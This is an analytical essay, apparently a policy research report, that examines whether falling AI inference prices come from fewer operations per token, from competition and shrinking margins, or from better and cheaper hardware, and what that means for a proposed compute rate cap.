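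Companies also find ways to get more out of the same chips. In a July 2026 announcement quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI said that its engineers and GPT-5.6 models had improved the low-level programs that run on its chips, in work that cut the cost of serving the models by 20%. If the hosts of an open-weight model made the same improvement and passed on the saving, the lower price would appear as a 1.25-fold fall in operations under Gundlach and colleagues' method, even if each token needed as many operations as before.

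The researchers have described the remainder in different ways. In the earlier post, they warn that their "algorithmic innovations" include some that "do not strictly save FLOPS", such as better scheduling and quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision. In the March 2026 paper, Gundlach and colleagues say that the estimate measures the reduction in operations needed for a given problem. The method is no better than before at separating that reduction from the other innovations, so the earlier description is more accurate.

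They also compare their result with a study that found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency between 2023 and 2025 after controlling for hardware, which is only about 1.8-fold a year.

### What counts as algorithmic progress

The remainder is often called "algorithmic progress", which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls "a bit of a misnomer" because it also includes better training data. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the agreement between three well-known estimates of this progress is a coincidence. They put the time for AI to become twice as efficient at eight months, six months and seven and a half months, but two are about training and only Gundlach and colleagues' is about inference.

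Byrnes divides algorithmic progress into five categories. They would have different effects on a cap:

| Category | Examples | Effect on operations at inference |
|---|---|---|
| Better learning algorithms | The Transformer, the design behind today's language models; using only some parameters for each token | Fewer, if a smaller or sparser model does the same work |
| Longer context | Methods that let a model handle long texts without running out of memory | Mixed, since much of the gain is in memory |
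| Optimisations | Lower precision, better use of many chips at once | Little or none |
| Better data | Material written by experts; training small models on the output of large ones | Fewer, if a smaller model reaches the same quality |
| New kinds of training and ability | Learning from human feedback, reasoning at length, handling images | Unclear: reasoning adds tokens but can make a small model good enough |

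Byrnes thinks that, apart from the Transformer, better learning algorithms have made training less than 10 times more efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year. Optimisations can bring gains of perhaps a factor of 20 if the starting point is crude, but these gains are limited because a chip can't be more than 100% busy and a number can't take up less than one bit.

Byrnes tests the plausibility of his account with nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 and training nanochat cost $73, a fall of about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests that this could consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper chips, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimisations and 8 from better data. These are guesses, and he says he has no experience of training language models, but they show that the remainder after accounting for hardware can combine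 several causes. Here that remainder is a factor of 100, and optimisations make up a fifth of it on a log scale. If the same were true of inference, removing optimisations would reduce the remainder from 3.2 to 2.5.

Readers challenged Byrnes on the optimisations, and one pointed out that the share of peak speed achieved in large training runs has stayed between 30% and 55% since 2019, with no clear trend. Byrnes accepted this and revised the post. He now argues that engineers have to keep optimising to stop utilisation from falling, because each new generation of chips and each larger cluster is harder to keep busy. This gives some reason to doubt that utilisation explains much of the remainder. But the figures are for training, where the chips have plenty of work to do at once. Inference can leave chips waiting for memory or for requests, so its utilisation has more room to rise.

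### Distillation

Byrnes accepts that the computation needed for inference at a given quality falls by a factor of about 3 a year. He thinks the main cause is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger and better one. As the largest models improve, the small models trained on their output also improve and reach scores that used to require a bigger model.

One reader objected that distillation should raise efficiency once, not steadily, because after every small model is distilled, small models improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied that one developer might distil an older model into a new one with 100 billion parameters, while another distils a better model into one with 40 billion. The smaller model might score just as well because its teacher was better. Operations per token would then have fallen by a factor of 2.5 with no improvement in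 the distillation method. The reader conceded that this could happen, and Byrnes seems to be right, because small and large models can improve at the same pace while the size needed for a fixed score keeps falling.

If distillation is the main cause, Gundlach and colleagues are right about what matters most for a cap, because a model with fewer active parameters needs fewer operations. But the trend would then depend on larger models continuing to improve. Aguirre's proposal also limits the total computation behind any output to 10²⁷ operations. If that limit held back the largest models, their distilled versions would have less to learn from, and the number of operations needed would probably fall more slowly. A trend measured while training budgets were growing rapidly may therefore overstate how fast a rate cap would loosen under the full proposal.

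Another worry is that distilled models match larger ones mainly on benchmarks. A small model can learn to answer questions like those in GPQA Diamond from a large model's worked answers, but it has less room to store facts and may do worse on unfamiliar work. It would then reach the required score without being able to replace the larger model. Contaminated tests would have a similar effect. Zhu's results show how sensitive a price index can be to a few suspect benchmarks.

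Inflated test scores would bias the annual rate only if the inflation grew over time. If every model looked twice as good on the test as in ordinary use, the rate of decline would be the same. But suppose the older models' scores were accurate, while the newest models would have to be twice as large to perform as well in ordinary use as they do on the test. Over the 18 months of Gundlach and colleagues' data, this would inflate the annual factor by 1.6, and the real factor for GPQA Diamond would be 2.0 instead of 3.2. We can't tell from their data whether this happened, because they compare models on one test at a time. A better check would be to match models on one benchmark and then compare them on tasks written after both were released.

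### Evidence from training

Studies of training offer a way to check the estimate without using prices. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines them with Gundlach and colleagues' result. Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, wants to know whether AI could keep speeding up AI research with a fixed stock of chips. The answer depends on how quickly AI can do more work with the same computation, so he averages four estimates of that rate:

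| What the estimate measures | Rate in logs | Annual factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference prices of open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, after removing chip costs | 1.17 | 3.2 | 1/2 |
| Computation needed to train a language model to a given standard, 2012 to 2023 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 1/6 |
| Computation needed to train an image-recognition model to a given standard | 0.92 | 2.5 | 1/6 |
| The part of the gain in training language models that doesn't depend on their scale | 0.09 | 1.1 | 1/6 |
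| Weighted average | 0.92 | 2.5 | |

Tadepalli gives the inference estimate half the weight because it is the only one that measures the right thing. He doesn't rely on it alone because it comes from a few open-weight models over a short period, while the training studies cover about a decade and count operations directly. His 95% range for the combined rate is a factor of 1.5 to 7.5 a year (0.42 to 2.02 in natural logs).

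The highest of the four rates is 13 times the lowest. Tadepalli finds that knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty in his model about whether AI research could accelerate by itself, compared with 24% for all his other inputs together.

The lowest rate comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), another paper led by Gundlach. The researchers trained language models with and without certain innovations, then estimated how much compute each would save at larger scales. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but by Tadepalli's calculation, all but a factor of 2.6 came from changes that help more as models get bigger. The most important was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which made up 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

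Byrnes uses this result to argue that the rate of 0.99 is misleading. Suppose the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was ten times greater at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale. If developers had adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then only built bigger models, the usual method would report a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, though nobody had changed the algorithm. The low estimate also has a weakness, criticised by Epoch AI, because it extrapolates to 10²³ operations from experiments that used at most 10¹⁸.

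The inference rate of 1.17 shouldn't equal the main training rate of 0.99, although Tadepalli finds it reassuring that they are close. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text. Developers who want the best model for a given training budget usually scale both together, so a model with half the parameters takes about a quarter of the computation to train, but still needs half the operations to process each token. Gundlach and colleagues use the same relationship to justify the form of their regression.

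By this rule, if training computation falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, operations per token fall by a factor of only 1.6. If we halve all three training rates in Tadepalli's table, the weighted average drops from 0.92 to 0.75 a year in logs, and 0.75 is a factor of 2.1. Progress sustains itself in his model only if efficiency grows faster than research staff, which grows by 0.86 a year in logs, so halving the rates moves the average from just above that threshold to below it.

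Developers can depart from the rule by training a small model for much longer than usual, which improves it without adding operations per token. Tadepalli cites an estimate that a tenfold saving at inference requires 10 to 100 times as much training computation. Inference efficiency could therefore improve faster than training efficiency for as long as developers are willing to pay for the extra training. This may be why Gundlach and colleagues' estimate is higher, but rising utilisation or their choice of models could also explain it.

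Some estimates of progress in training are far higher than any of the four. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the training computation needed to match an earlier model's capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on how the trends are averaged. A reader replied that a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. Their developers had used a great deal of computation to make up for inefficient methods, the reader argued, so almost any good model that followed would look like a breakthrough. Gundlach and colleagues' price frontier is open to the same objection, because its first points include wasteful models that had few earlier rivals to keep them off it.

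## The view that competition and pricing explain much of the decline

The journalist 张 (2026) reports in *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* that in late July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its low-cost model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and that of the mid-tier GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. The models themselves did not change, so each token presumably took the same number of operations. OpenAI had announced that month that better software made these models 20% cheaper to serve. That saving would cover all of Terra's price cut but only a small part of Luna's. Luna's price fell by a factor of 5, while the software saving reduced its serving cost by a factor of only 1.25. Unless OpenAI had also found other savings, the ratio of Luna's price to its serving cost fell by a factor of 4.

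Price cuts like Luna's suggest that competition may also explain falling prices. Sellers charge a lot for a new ability while few rivals have it, then accept thinner margins as others catch up. If this explains much of the decline, price trends overstate how fast a compute rate cap would loosen.

### Premiums on new abilities

Prices fall fastest for new abilities. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given benchmark score falls by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches that score, or a factor of 75 a year. Two years later, it falls by 32% a quarter, or a factor of 4.7 a year. They suggest that AI companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

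Competition could explain the whole slowdown only if markups started very high. If the rate of decline, measured in logs, slows evenly over the two years, the price of reaching a given score falls about 350-fold. It would have fallen only 22-fold at the slower rate throughout. For competition to explain the difference, the ratio of price to cost would have to start 16 times higher than it ends. If sellers ended up selling at cost, their initial gross margin (the share of revenue left after paying to serve customers) would have to be 94%, which is higher than any margin reported for OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

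Operations per task could also fall fastest soon after a large model first reaches a score, as developers distil it into smaller models. Price records are easier to break while few models have reached that score.

We can't separate these explanations by watching the price of the first model, because developers rarely change a price after launch. Usually a cheaper model comes out instead, and outsiders can't tell whether it needs fewer operations or its seller accepts a lower margin.

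Even if the early premium is real, it may not change the long-run estimate much. Suppose competition has removed the premium by the time a score is two years old, and markups stay steady after that. Dividing the later factor of 4.7 by 1.4 to account for cheaper chips leaves 3.4 a year, close to the 3.2 that Gundlach and colleagues found for GPQA Diamond. The agreement may be a coincidence, since both figures could include the effect of higher utilisation. But it suggests that Roodman and Bye could be right about the early declines and a cap could still loosen about threefold a year.

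### The price war of 2024

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* argues that in May 2024 competition replaced technology as the main cause of falling prices. Three events support the date. OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens, compared with $30 for GPT-4. The Chinese company DeepSeek offered its V2 model for $0.14, and OpenAI followed in July with GPT-4o mini at $0.15.

The paper finds the date with a Chow test, which checks whether a trend changed at a particular moment. The test fits one line to all the prices, then fits separate lines to the prices before and after the date. It compares the errors with the statistic

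F = [(E₁ − E₂) ÷ k] ÷ [E₂ ÷ (n − 2k)]

where E₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, E₂ is the sum around the two separate lines, k is the number of coefficients in each line and n is the number of prices. A large F means that two lines fit much better than one. The sample has 16 prices from before the break and 44 from after it, and F is 5.74. With two coefficients per line, this means that splitting the data removed about 17% of the squared error.

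The paper's p-value of 0.005 applies to a break date chosen in advance, but the paper tested every candidate date and kept the one with the highest F. If the trend had never changed, a gap this large would arise by chance only once in 200 tries at a preselected date, but more often in a search across many dates. Such a search therefore needs a higher F threshold, usually about 5.9 for significance at the 5% level, which the result narrowly misses.

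A break in these prices also wouldn't show what caused it. The sample pools expensive and cheap models from several companies, so the trend can change because more cheap models enter the sample. The new models of 2024 may also have been cheaper to run. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* itself credits DeepSeek's later V3 model with an 18-fold saving in computation per token, because it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. A company that enters the market with an efficient design brings competition and technical progress at the same time.

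The paper's other main method, frontier analysis, gives the opposite answer for the same period. It scores each model by how much quality it offers for its price, compared with the best offer on the market:

efficiency = (quality ÷ price) ÷ (best quality ÷ price available)

The paper divides improvement over time into "efficiency catch-up", which is how far models have moved towards the best offer, and "technological change", which is how far the best offer has improved. Between the first and last quarters of 2024, it estimates technological change at a factor of 4.13 and catch-up at 0.99. It concludes that technology drove the improvement, although it uses a break test to attribute the same period mostly to competition.

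This estimate of technological change can't exclude profit margins, because the method measures cost only by price. Suppose the model with the best ratio of quality to price scores 80 and costs $1. If its owner cuts the price to $0.50 to win customers, the ratio doubles, and the method counts that doubling as technological change even though the model is the same.

Prices in the sample differ by a factor of up to 15,000, far more than the quality scores, so the cheapest models form the frontier almost regardless of their quality. In March 2026, only two of the 318 models were on the frontier, both from the company Liquid and priced at $0.01 per million tokens. Changing the quality scores by up to 20% left the efficiency ranking the same. The method measures no technological change from late 2024 to late 2025, although the cost of a fixed benchmark score was falling quickly.

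The strongest evidence for market power in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* is a price comparison of two reasoning models. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, and in early 2025 DeepSeek offered R1 for $0.55. The paper argues that the high price of reasoning must have reflected market power, since no company could profitably sell it for $0.55 if it were inherently expensive. This assumes that R1 was profitable and that o1 cost about as little to run. OpenAI hasn't published o1's size, so some of the 27-fold gap could come from o1 needing more computation per token. The premium for reasoning also returned the next quarter, when the paper's figure was $10 for reasoning models and $0.43 for other models.

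The market became less concentrated. OpenAI's share fell from 65% in early 2023 to 34% in early 2026, while DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13% within 18 months. More competition would normally reduce margins, but we can't tell from market shares by how much.

### Price cuts and cheaper choices in 2026

Two indices of what customers pay fell sharply in 2026. Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, tracks what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. By late October, its index was down 48% from its February peak of $1.22 per million tokens, according to *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026). Silicon Data's index, which covers a wider range of models, was down 54% from its late-May peak of $2.07. Measuring from a peak makes any fall look faster, so neither figure is a good guide to the annual rate.

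Both indices average over the tokens that customers buy, so they fall when sellers cut prices and also when customers move to cheaper models. Suppose a large model has 100 billion active parameters and costs $10 per million tokens, and a small one has 20 billion and costs $2. At first, customers buy 80% of their tokens from the large model.

| | Before | After a price cut | After switching |
|---|---|---|---|
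| Price of large model | $10 | $5.24 | $10 |
| Price of small model | $2 | $1.05 | $2 |
| Share of tokens from large model | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| Average price per million tokens | $8.40 | $4.40 | $4.40 |
| Average operations per token | 168 billion | 168 billion | 88 billion |

The average price falls by 48% in both cases, but only switching can change the number of operations. If the small model does the same tasks in the same number of tokens, average operations per task fall by a factor of 1.9. If it needs five times as many tokens, each task switched to it takes as many operations as before.

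Even a real saving from switching would not help an operator who already used the small model wherever it was good enough. The small model was available at $2 all along, so neither the fixed-capability price nor the minimum number of operations needed for the task has changed. But if the small model is new and has only just become good enough, customers benefit from technical progress by switching, and the cap loosens.

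Some of the switching in 2026 looks like an effort to save money. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) describes companies setting defaults that steer employees away from the most advanced models. Those models' share of usage on Ramp fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. Over about the same period, the average price per token fell by 38% at OpenAI and 22% at Anthropic.

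Customers leaving the most advanced models could have lowered the average price across the two companies by at most 15%, and that assumes the other models were free. If the advanced models cost five times as much as the others, the change in shares would lower the average by only 10%. Most of the drop must therefore have come from price cuts, moves between models of the same class, or a shift to cheaper kinds of token.

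Cached tokens are one of those cheaper kinds. An AI agent working on a long task rereads much of the same text, and the provider can store some of the earlier calculation instead of repeating it. Cached tokens therefore take fewer operations, and providers charge much less for them. Chris Clark of OpenRouter told Phillips that the growing use of agents was pulling down average prices for this reason.

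Silicon Data's head of research gives customers' move to open-weight models as one reason for the fall in its index, but the size of that move depends on which customers we count. Roytburg reports that only 3.6% of the businesses on Ramp use open-source or Chinese models, and Ramp's index excludes these models by design. Fortune (2026) reports that Chinese models supplied 57% of the tokens that US firms used on OpenRouter in one week of July. OpenRouter's customers are probably unusually quick to change models.

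### Margins in company accounts

A more direct way to measure margins is to subtract a provider's cost of serving customers from its revenue. Dividing the result by revenue gives the gross margin, and

markup = 1 ÷ (1 − gross margin)

so a margin of 50% is a markup of 2. If the margin rises while prices are falling, costs must be falling faster than prices. If the seller starts to subsidise its customers, prices fall faster than costs. Two invented examples show how large the difference can be:

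| | Price | Gross margin | Cost of serving | Fall in price | Fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising margin | $10 → $2 | 20% → 60% | $8 → $0.80 | 5-fold | 10-fold |
| Growing subsidy | $10 → $1 | 50% → −100% | $5 → $2 | 10-fold | 2.5-fold |

OpenAI's gross margin has changed very little compared with the fall in prices. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $5.7 billion and spent $3.5 billion on serving customers, mainly on inference, according to a report by The Information relayed in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026). That is a gross margin of 39%, up from 33% a year earlier, so its markup (revenue divided by the cost of serving customers) rose from about 1.5 to 1.6. If its mix of products stayed the same, its costs must have fallen slightly faster than its prices. 张 gives a margin of 42% for the whole of 2025, which suggests that the margin slipped after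 that.

These margins only roughly indicate the markup on tokens. About 60% of OpenAI's revenue comes from ChatGPT subscriptions, for which customers pay a fixed monthly fee regardless of how many tokens they use. The margins also depend on how the company classifies the cost of serving free users.

The newest figures for Anthropic come from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October ahead of a share listing. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that in early 2025 the company earned about $0.40 for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure. By the June quarter of 2026, it earned $2.08. Because this spending includes training, the fivefold rise doesn't show that the markup also rose fivefold. Sales may have grown faster than the training budget.

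The $2.08 does set a minimum for the markup on computing. If Anthropic used all of its computing to serve customers, its revenue was 2.08 times the cost of that computing, a margin of 52%. If half went to training, the markup was about 4.2. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) had estimated a gross margin of 44% for that quarter, which now looks too low unless Anthropic has large serving costs besides computing. The headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives a much higher figure. If that is the margin on serving customers in the same quarter, the markup was 6.7 and less than a third of the computing budget went to serving them.

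Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing then fell to about $1.70 in the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports revenue of $16.8 billion, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion. The price cuts Anthropic announced in August would lower this ratio, but so would spending more on training.

In March 2025, DeepSeek published the most detailed account of serving costs. Over one day, it served its V3 and R1 models on an average of about 227 machines, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips. At a rent of $2 per chip per hour, the machines cost $87,072 for the day. They processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. If DeepSeek had charged R1's list price for all of these tokens, it would have earned $562,027, about 6.5 times the rent. Its actual revenue was much lower, because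 V3 was cheaper, DeepSeek gave discounts at night, and people used its website and app for free. The rent also leaves out staff and training. Still, a customer who paid full price for R1 paid several times the cost of the computing.

Even margins this high could explain less than half of the price decline. At a factor of 13 a year, prices fall 169-fold in two years. If markups fell from 6.7 to 1 over that time, they would account for 37% of the fall in log price, and providers would have no margin left to cut. Over longer periods, markups could explain a smaller share of the decline.

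Supporters of the commercial view could reply that a company's average margin can stay the same while its margin on each ability falls, because new premium models keep arriving. A developer may earn a large markup on its newest model and almost nothing on its older abilities. This is plausible, and it fits the faster decline in the price of new abilities. Separate accounts for each model would settle the question, but the published accounts cover whole companies.

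#### Losses and subsidies

Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's summary, objected that prices fall partly because investors cover AI companies' losses. He suggested adding those losses back to the price and expected the decline to look much flatter as a result.

A subsidy speeds up the fall in prices only while it grows as a share of the cost. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026), which draws on audited accounts. Its revenue would have had to be 2.6 times as high to cover its costs. In the second quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion, so the factor was 2.8. Adding the losses back would nearly triple OpenAI's prices, but it would change the price trend over this period by less than 10%.

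Most of the loss comes from developing new models. OpenAI spent $8.6 billion on research and development in the first quarter of 2026, about four times its gross profit. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's gross profit during GPT-5's four months as its leading model probably didn't cover the cost of developing GPT-5. A company can lose money this way while charging more than it costs to serve each request, with investors paying for the research.

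### Do hosts of open-weight models sell near cost?

Gundlach and colleagues' estimate relies on hosts selling open-weight models at close to cost. There is some evidence that margins are thin. Erdil calculates that prices are less than twice cost, and TechNode (2026) reports estimated gross margins of 20% to 40% for Chinese model providers, which means their prices are 1.25 to 1.7 times cost.

DeepSeek's figures are harder to reconcile with selling near cost. Anyone could download R1 and compete with DeepSeek, but few could run it as cheaply. By the figures in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, R1's tokens cost about eighty times as much on a single machine as in a large cluster. A host with such a cluster has no reason to sell at cost if its rivals' costs are much higher, because it only needs to charge slightly less than they do. Competition can therefore leave the most efficient host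 with a large margin, and its price, the lowest on the market, may be closer to the second-best host's costs than to its own.

Price gaps between hosts of the same model are useful evidence because the operations per token are about the same, so a gap must come from the cost of chip time, the precision of the arithmetic, the speed of the service or the markup. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the lowest price of an old model sometimes rises when a cheap host stops offering it, which suggests such gaps exist. If every host had the same costs and sold at cost, one could leave without changing the price.

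Prices also vary widely between open-weight models. In July 2026, a million output tokens cost $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, $4.40 from Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $15 from Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to Fortune. This 17-fold range presumably reflects differences in model size rather than only markups. But Fortune also says Chinese AI companies are willing to sacrifice profit margins, which would make some of these prices a poor measure of cost.

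Other hosts may be selling at a loss. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers of open-weight models, spent two to three times their revenue, according to share-offering documents used in Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*. As with OpenAI, these losses include training, so they don't prove that the companies sell tokens below the cost of serving them. *Part II*, by the newsletter writer aiproem, describes thin margins in China and large platforms that bundle AI with other products and subsidise it. Platforms that profit from other products can sell tokens below cost for a long time.

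*Inside China's AI Monetization Engine*, by the same writer in aiproem, argues that discounted cached tokens make up most of what coding customers pay for, and that anyone who looks only at list prices will badly underestimate how much Chinese companies earn. Together, the two pieces suggest that margins vary widely by seller and product.

Gundlach and colleagues' estimate is especially sensitive to loss-making offers, because it uses the lowest price from any provider and then keeps only the models on the frontier.

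The estimate of operations depends more on whether hosts' markups change than on whether hosts sell exactly at cost. If every host charged 1.5 times its costs throughout the period, prices would fall at the same rate as costs. But if the typical markup fell from about 1.7 to 1.25 in a year, that alone would lower prices by a factor of about 1.33, and Gundlach and colleagues' remainder of 3.2 on GPQA Diamond would shrink to 2.4. If the markup rose by the same factor instead, the remainder would grow to 4.3.

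In the extreme case, the markup on the frontier would fall from DeepSeek's hypothetical 6.5 to 1 over the 18 months of their data. That is a factor of 3.5 a year, enough to account for the entire remainder without any saving in operations. This is unlikely, because models on the early frontier would have to be sold at DeepSeek's full-price markup and models on the later frontier with no margin. The smaller change, from 1.7 to 1.25, stays within the range of margins that TechNode reports, but would leave most of the remainder unexplained.

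## The view that better hardware explains more than is usually allowed

Gundlach and colleagues attribute 21% of the price decline on GPQA Diamond and 15% on AIME to cheaper chips. Both shares depend on a single number, h, the factor by which the amount of computing a dollar buys grows each year. Any hardware improvement that h leaves out is counted in the rest of the decline.

The usual estimate of hardware improvement, h, is based on the rated speed of leading chips and their price when new. Companies that sell tokens care more about what it costs to run a chip for an hour and how many tokens it produces in that time. By those measures, hardware may have improved much faster than h. It would then explain more of the decline in inference cost, and a rate cap would loosen more slowly than the remainder after subtracting h implies.

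### What a dollar spent on chips buys

The usual figure for hardware improvement is 30% a year, which Rahman found by comparing the release prices of leading chips. Epoch AI has since published a series on the chips companies actually bought, covering 24 kinds from 2023 to 2025. For each quarter, it divides the total performance of all chips sold by the total spent on them, so chips that sell in large numbers count for more. Performance per dollar rose 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave that rate in November 2026.

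Performance here means bit-operations per second, which is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or twice as many on 8-bit numbers, scores 1.6 × 10¹⁶ either way, so it can't look better just because its maker quotes its speed at lower precision. But if a host switches to 8-bit numbers and gets twice as many operations from the same chip, the series doesn't change, and the saving is counted in the remainder.

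A dollar bought about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. Growth was 40% a year measured between those two points, or 49% measured by fitting a line through all twelve quarters. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than chips bought in 2024.

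Gundlach and colleagues' prices begin in April 2024, just before this surge. If hosts had served every model on newly bought chips, h would have been about 1.9 rather than 1.43. But hosts keep older chips running. In Epoch AI's data, the performance per dollar of the combined stock of chips sold since the start of 2023 rose by about 45% a year between mid-2024 and the end of 2025, close to the long-run trend. The better figure depends on which chips set the price of a token. When there is spare capacity, a host with new chips can undercut one with old chips, so the higher figure applies. In a shortage, customers need the old chips too, and prices stay high enough to keep them running, so the lower figure applies.

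The newer measure also shows faster progress over a longer period. After inflation, Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, but it has roughly 200 times the performance. Its performance per dollar is therefore about 37 times higher, which again comes to 49% a year. Epoch AI's figures imply a similar rate between the P100 and the H100, so Blackwell can't be the main reason the newer trend is steeper than the older one. The difference must come mostly from the methods. For instance, Epoch AI's older prices include a share of the whole server, while the newer ones cover only the chip.

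A chip's price also includes its maker's profit. Google and Amazon design their own chips, and Epoch AI values them at roughly what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. By that measure, Google's TPU v6e gives about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300. A provider that moved its models from Nvidia's chips to its own could save a lot of money without any advance in chip technology.

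### Renting a chip

A host that rents its chips pays rent instead of the purchase price, and rents rose sharply in 2026. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, tracks one-year H100 contracts through a monthly survey of more than 100 cloud companies and customers. H100 rents rose because AI agents and open-weight models increased demand for computing, while more expensive memory raised server prices and delayed new supply. Most people in the market had expected these rents to fall as Blackwell chips arrived.

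Other sources cover newer chips and later months. The investor Tunguz used a rental index to track the price of the B200, a Blackwell chip. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) calculated median on-demand prices from providers' listings, and IntuitionLabs compared H100 price lists.

| Chip and type of rental | Earlier price per chip-hour | Later price per chip-hour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
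| H100, one-year contract | $1.70 (Oct 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | +38% |
| H100, prepaid at Amazon | $5.19 (Aug 2026) | $5.97 (Oct 2026) | +15% |
| H100, listed by Runpod | $3.29 (Aug 2026) | $3.99 (Oct 2026) | +21% |
| B200, rental index | $2.31 (early March 2026) | $4.95 (late April 2026) | +114% |
| Chips from 2024 or later, on demand | $2.12 (Oct 2024) | $5.45 (Nov 2026) | +157% |
| Chips from 2020 to 2023, on demand | $1.35 (Oct 2024) | $1.60 (Nov 2026) | +19% |
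| Older chips, on demand | $1.77 (Oct 2024) | $1.06 (Nov 2026) | −40% |

Price measures disagree even for a single chip. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares that mid-October transaction price with a median advertised price of $3.53, which is 29% higher. That gap is about as large as a year of progress on Rahman's trend. Advertised prices can also lag the market, and Sarı's medians shift as providers add and drop chips. Still, every measure rose except the one for the oldest chips. The B200's price kept rising and reached $9.52 by late November on the measure in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

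If chip-hours get dearer while tokens get cheaper, the remainder grows. For a host that rents,

price per task = chip-hours per task × rent per chip-hour × markup

Suppose the price of a task halves in a year while chip rents rise by 40%. Chip-hours per task must then have fallen by a factor of 2.8, unless the host accepted a thinner margin. Someone who assumed that chips had improved by the usual 49% in value for money would attribute only a factor of 1.3 of the same price fall to other causes.

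But the amount of computing in a chip-hour depends on the chip. If rents rose because the host moved to newer chips that do twice as much work per hour, those chips account for a factor of 2 out of the 2.8, leaving a factor of 1.4 for fewer operations and everything else. If the host paid more for the same chips, the whole 2.8 needs another explanation.

New chips lower a renter's costs only if their rent rises by less than their output. By Tunguz's figures, the B200 cost 14% more to rent than the older H200 in early March and 57% more in late April. The B200 reads memory about 67% faster. For work limited by memory speed, a dollar of rent therefore bought 47% more work on the B200 than on the H200 in March, but only 6% more in April, when most of the benefit went to the chips' owners.

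Market rents are a poor guide to what the largest AI developers pay, because those developers often rent under contracts of four or five years. Smaller companies tend to sign for one to three years, so a jump in rents affects them sooner.

H100 rents were lowest at about the time Gundlach and colleagues' data end, so cheaper chip-hours probably helped lower token prices during the period they studied. Adding this effect to the 49% would be wrong, because better new chips are one reason old ones become cheaper to rent. However, the same method applied to 2026 would subtract a hardware saving that many renters never received.

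### Running costs and real output

SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* puts the full hourly cost of owning and running a chip, including depreciation, at $2.21 for the GB200 and $2.65 for the newer GB300, or 20% more. The GB300 is up to 1.5 times as fast by its specifications, so its performance per dollar should be at most 1.25 times the GB200's.

In tests with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a very large open-weight model, the improvement reached a factor of 2.31 at the best of a range of settings. SemiAnalysis explains that the GB300's larger memory allows the model to be divided among chips in ways that don't fit on the GB200. The result shows how far real output can depart from specifications. If hosts passed on the whole saving, a calculation based on specifications would attribute a factor of 1.85 to fewer operations, even though the model hadn't changed.

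Nvidia claims that its GB300 systems produce tokens at as little as one thirty-fifth of the cost of Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, according to IT-Online. In Epoch AI's purchase-price series, the GB300 is only 2.3 times better value than the H100. Nvidia's figure is for demanding agent work and includes software improvements, so it isn't a typical gain from hardware alone.

A newer index from Epoch AI accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. By this index, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

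### The *Intelligence per Watt* experiment

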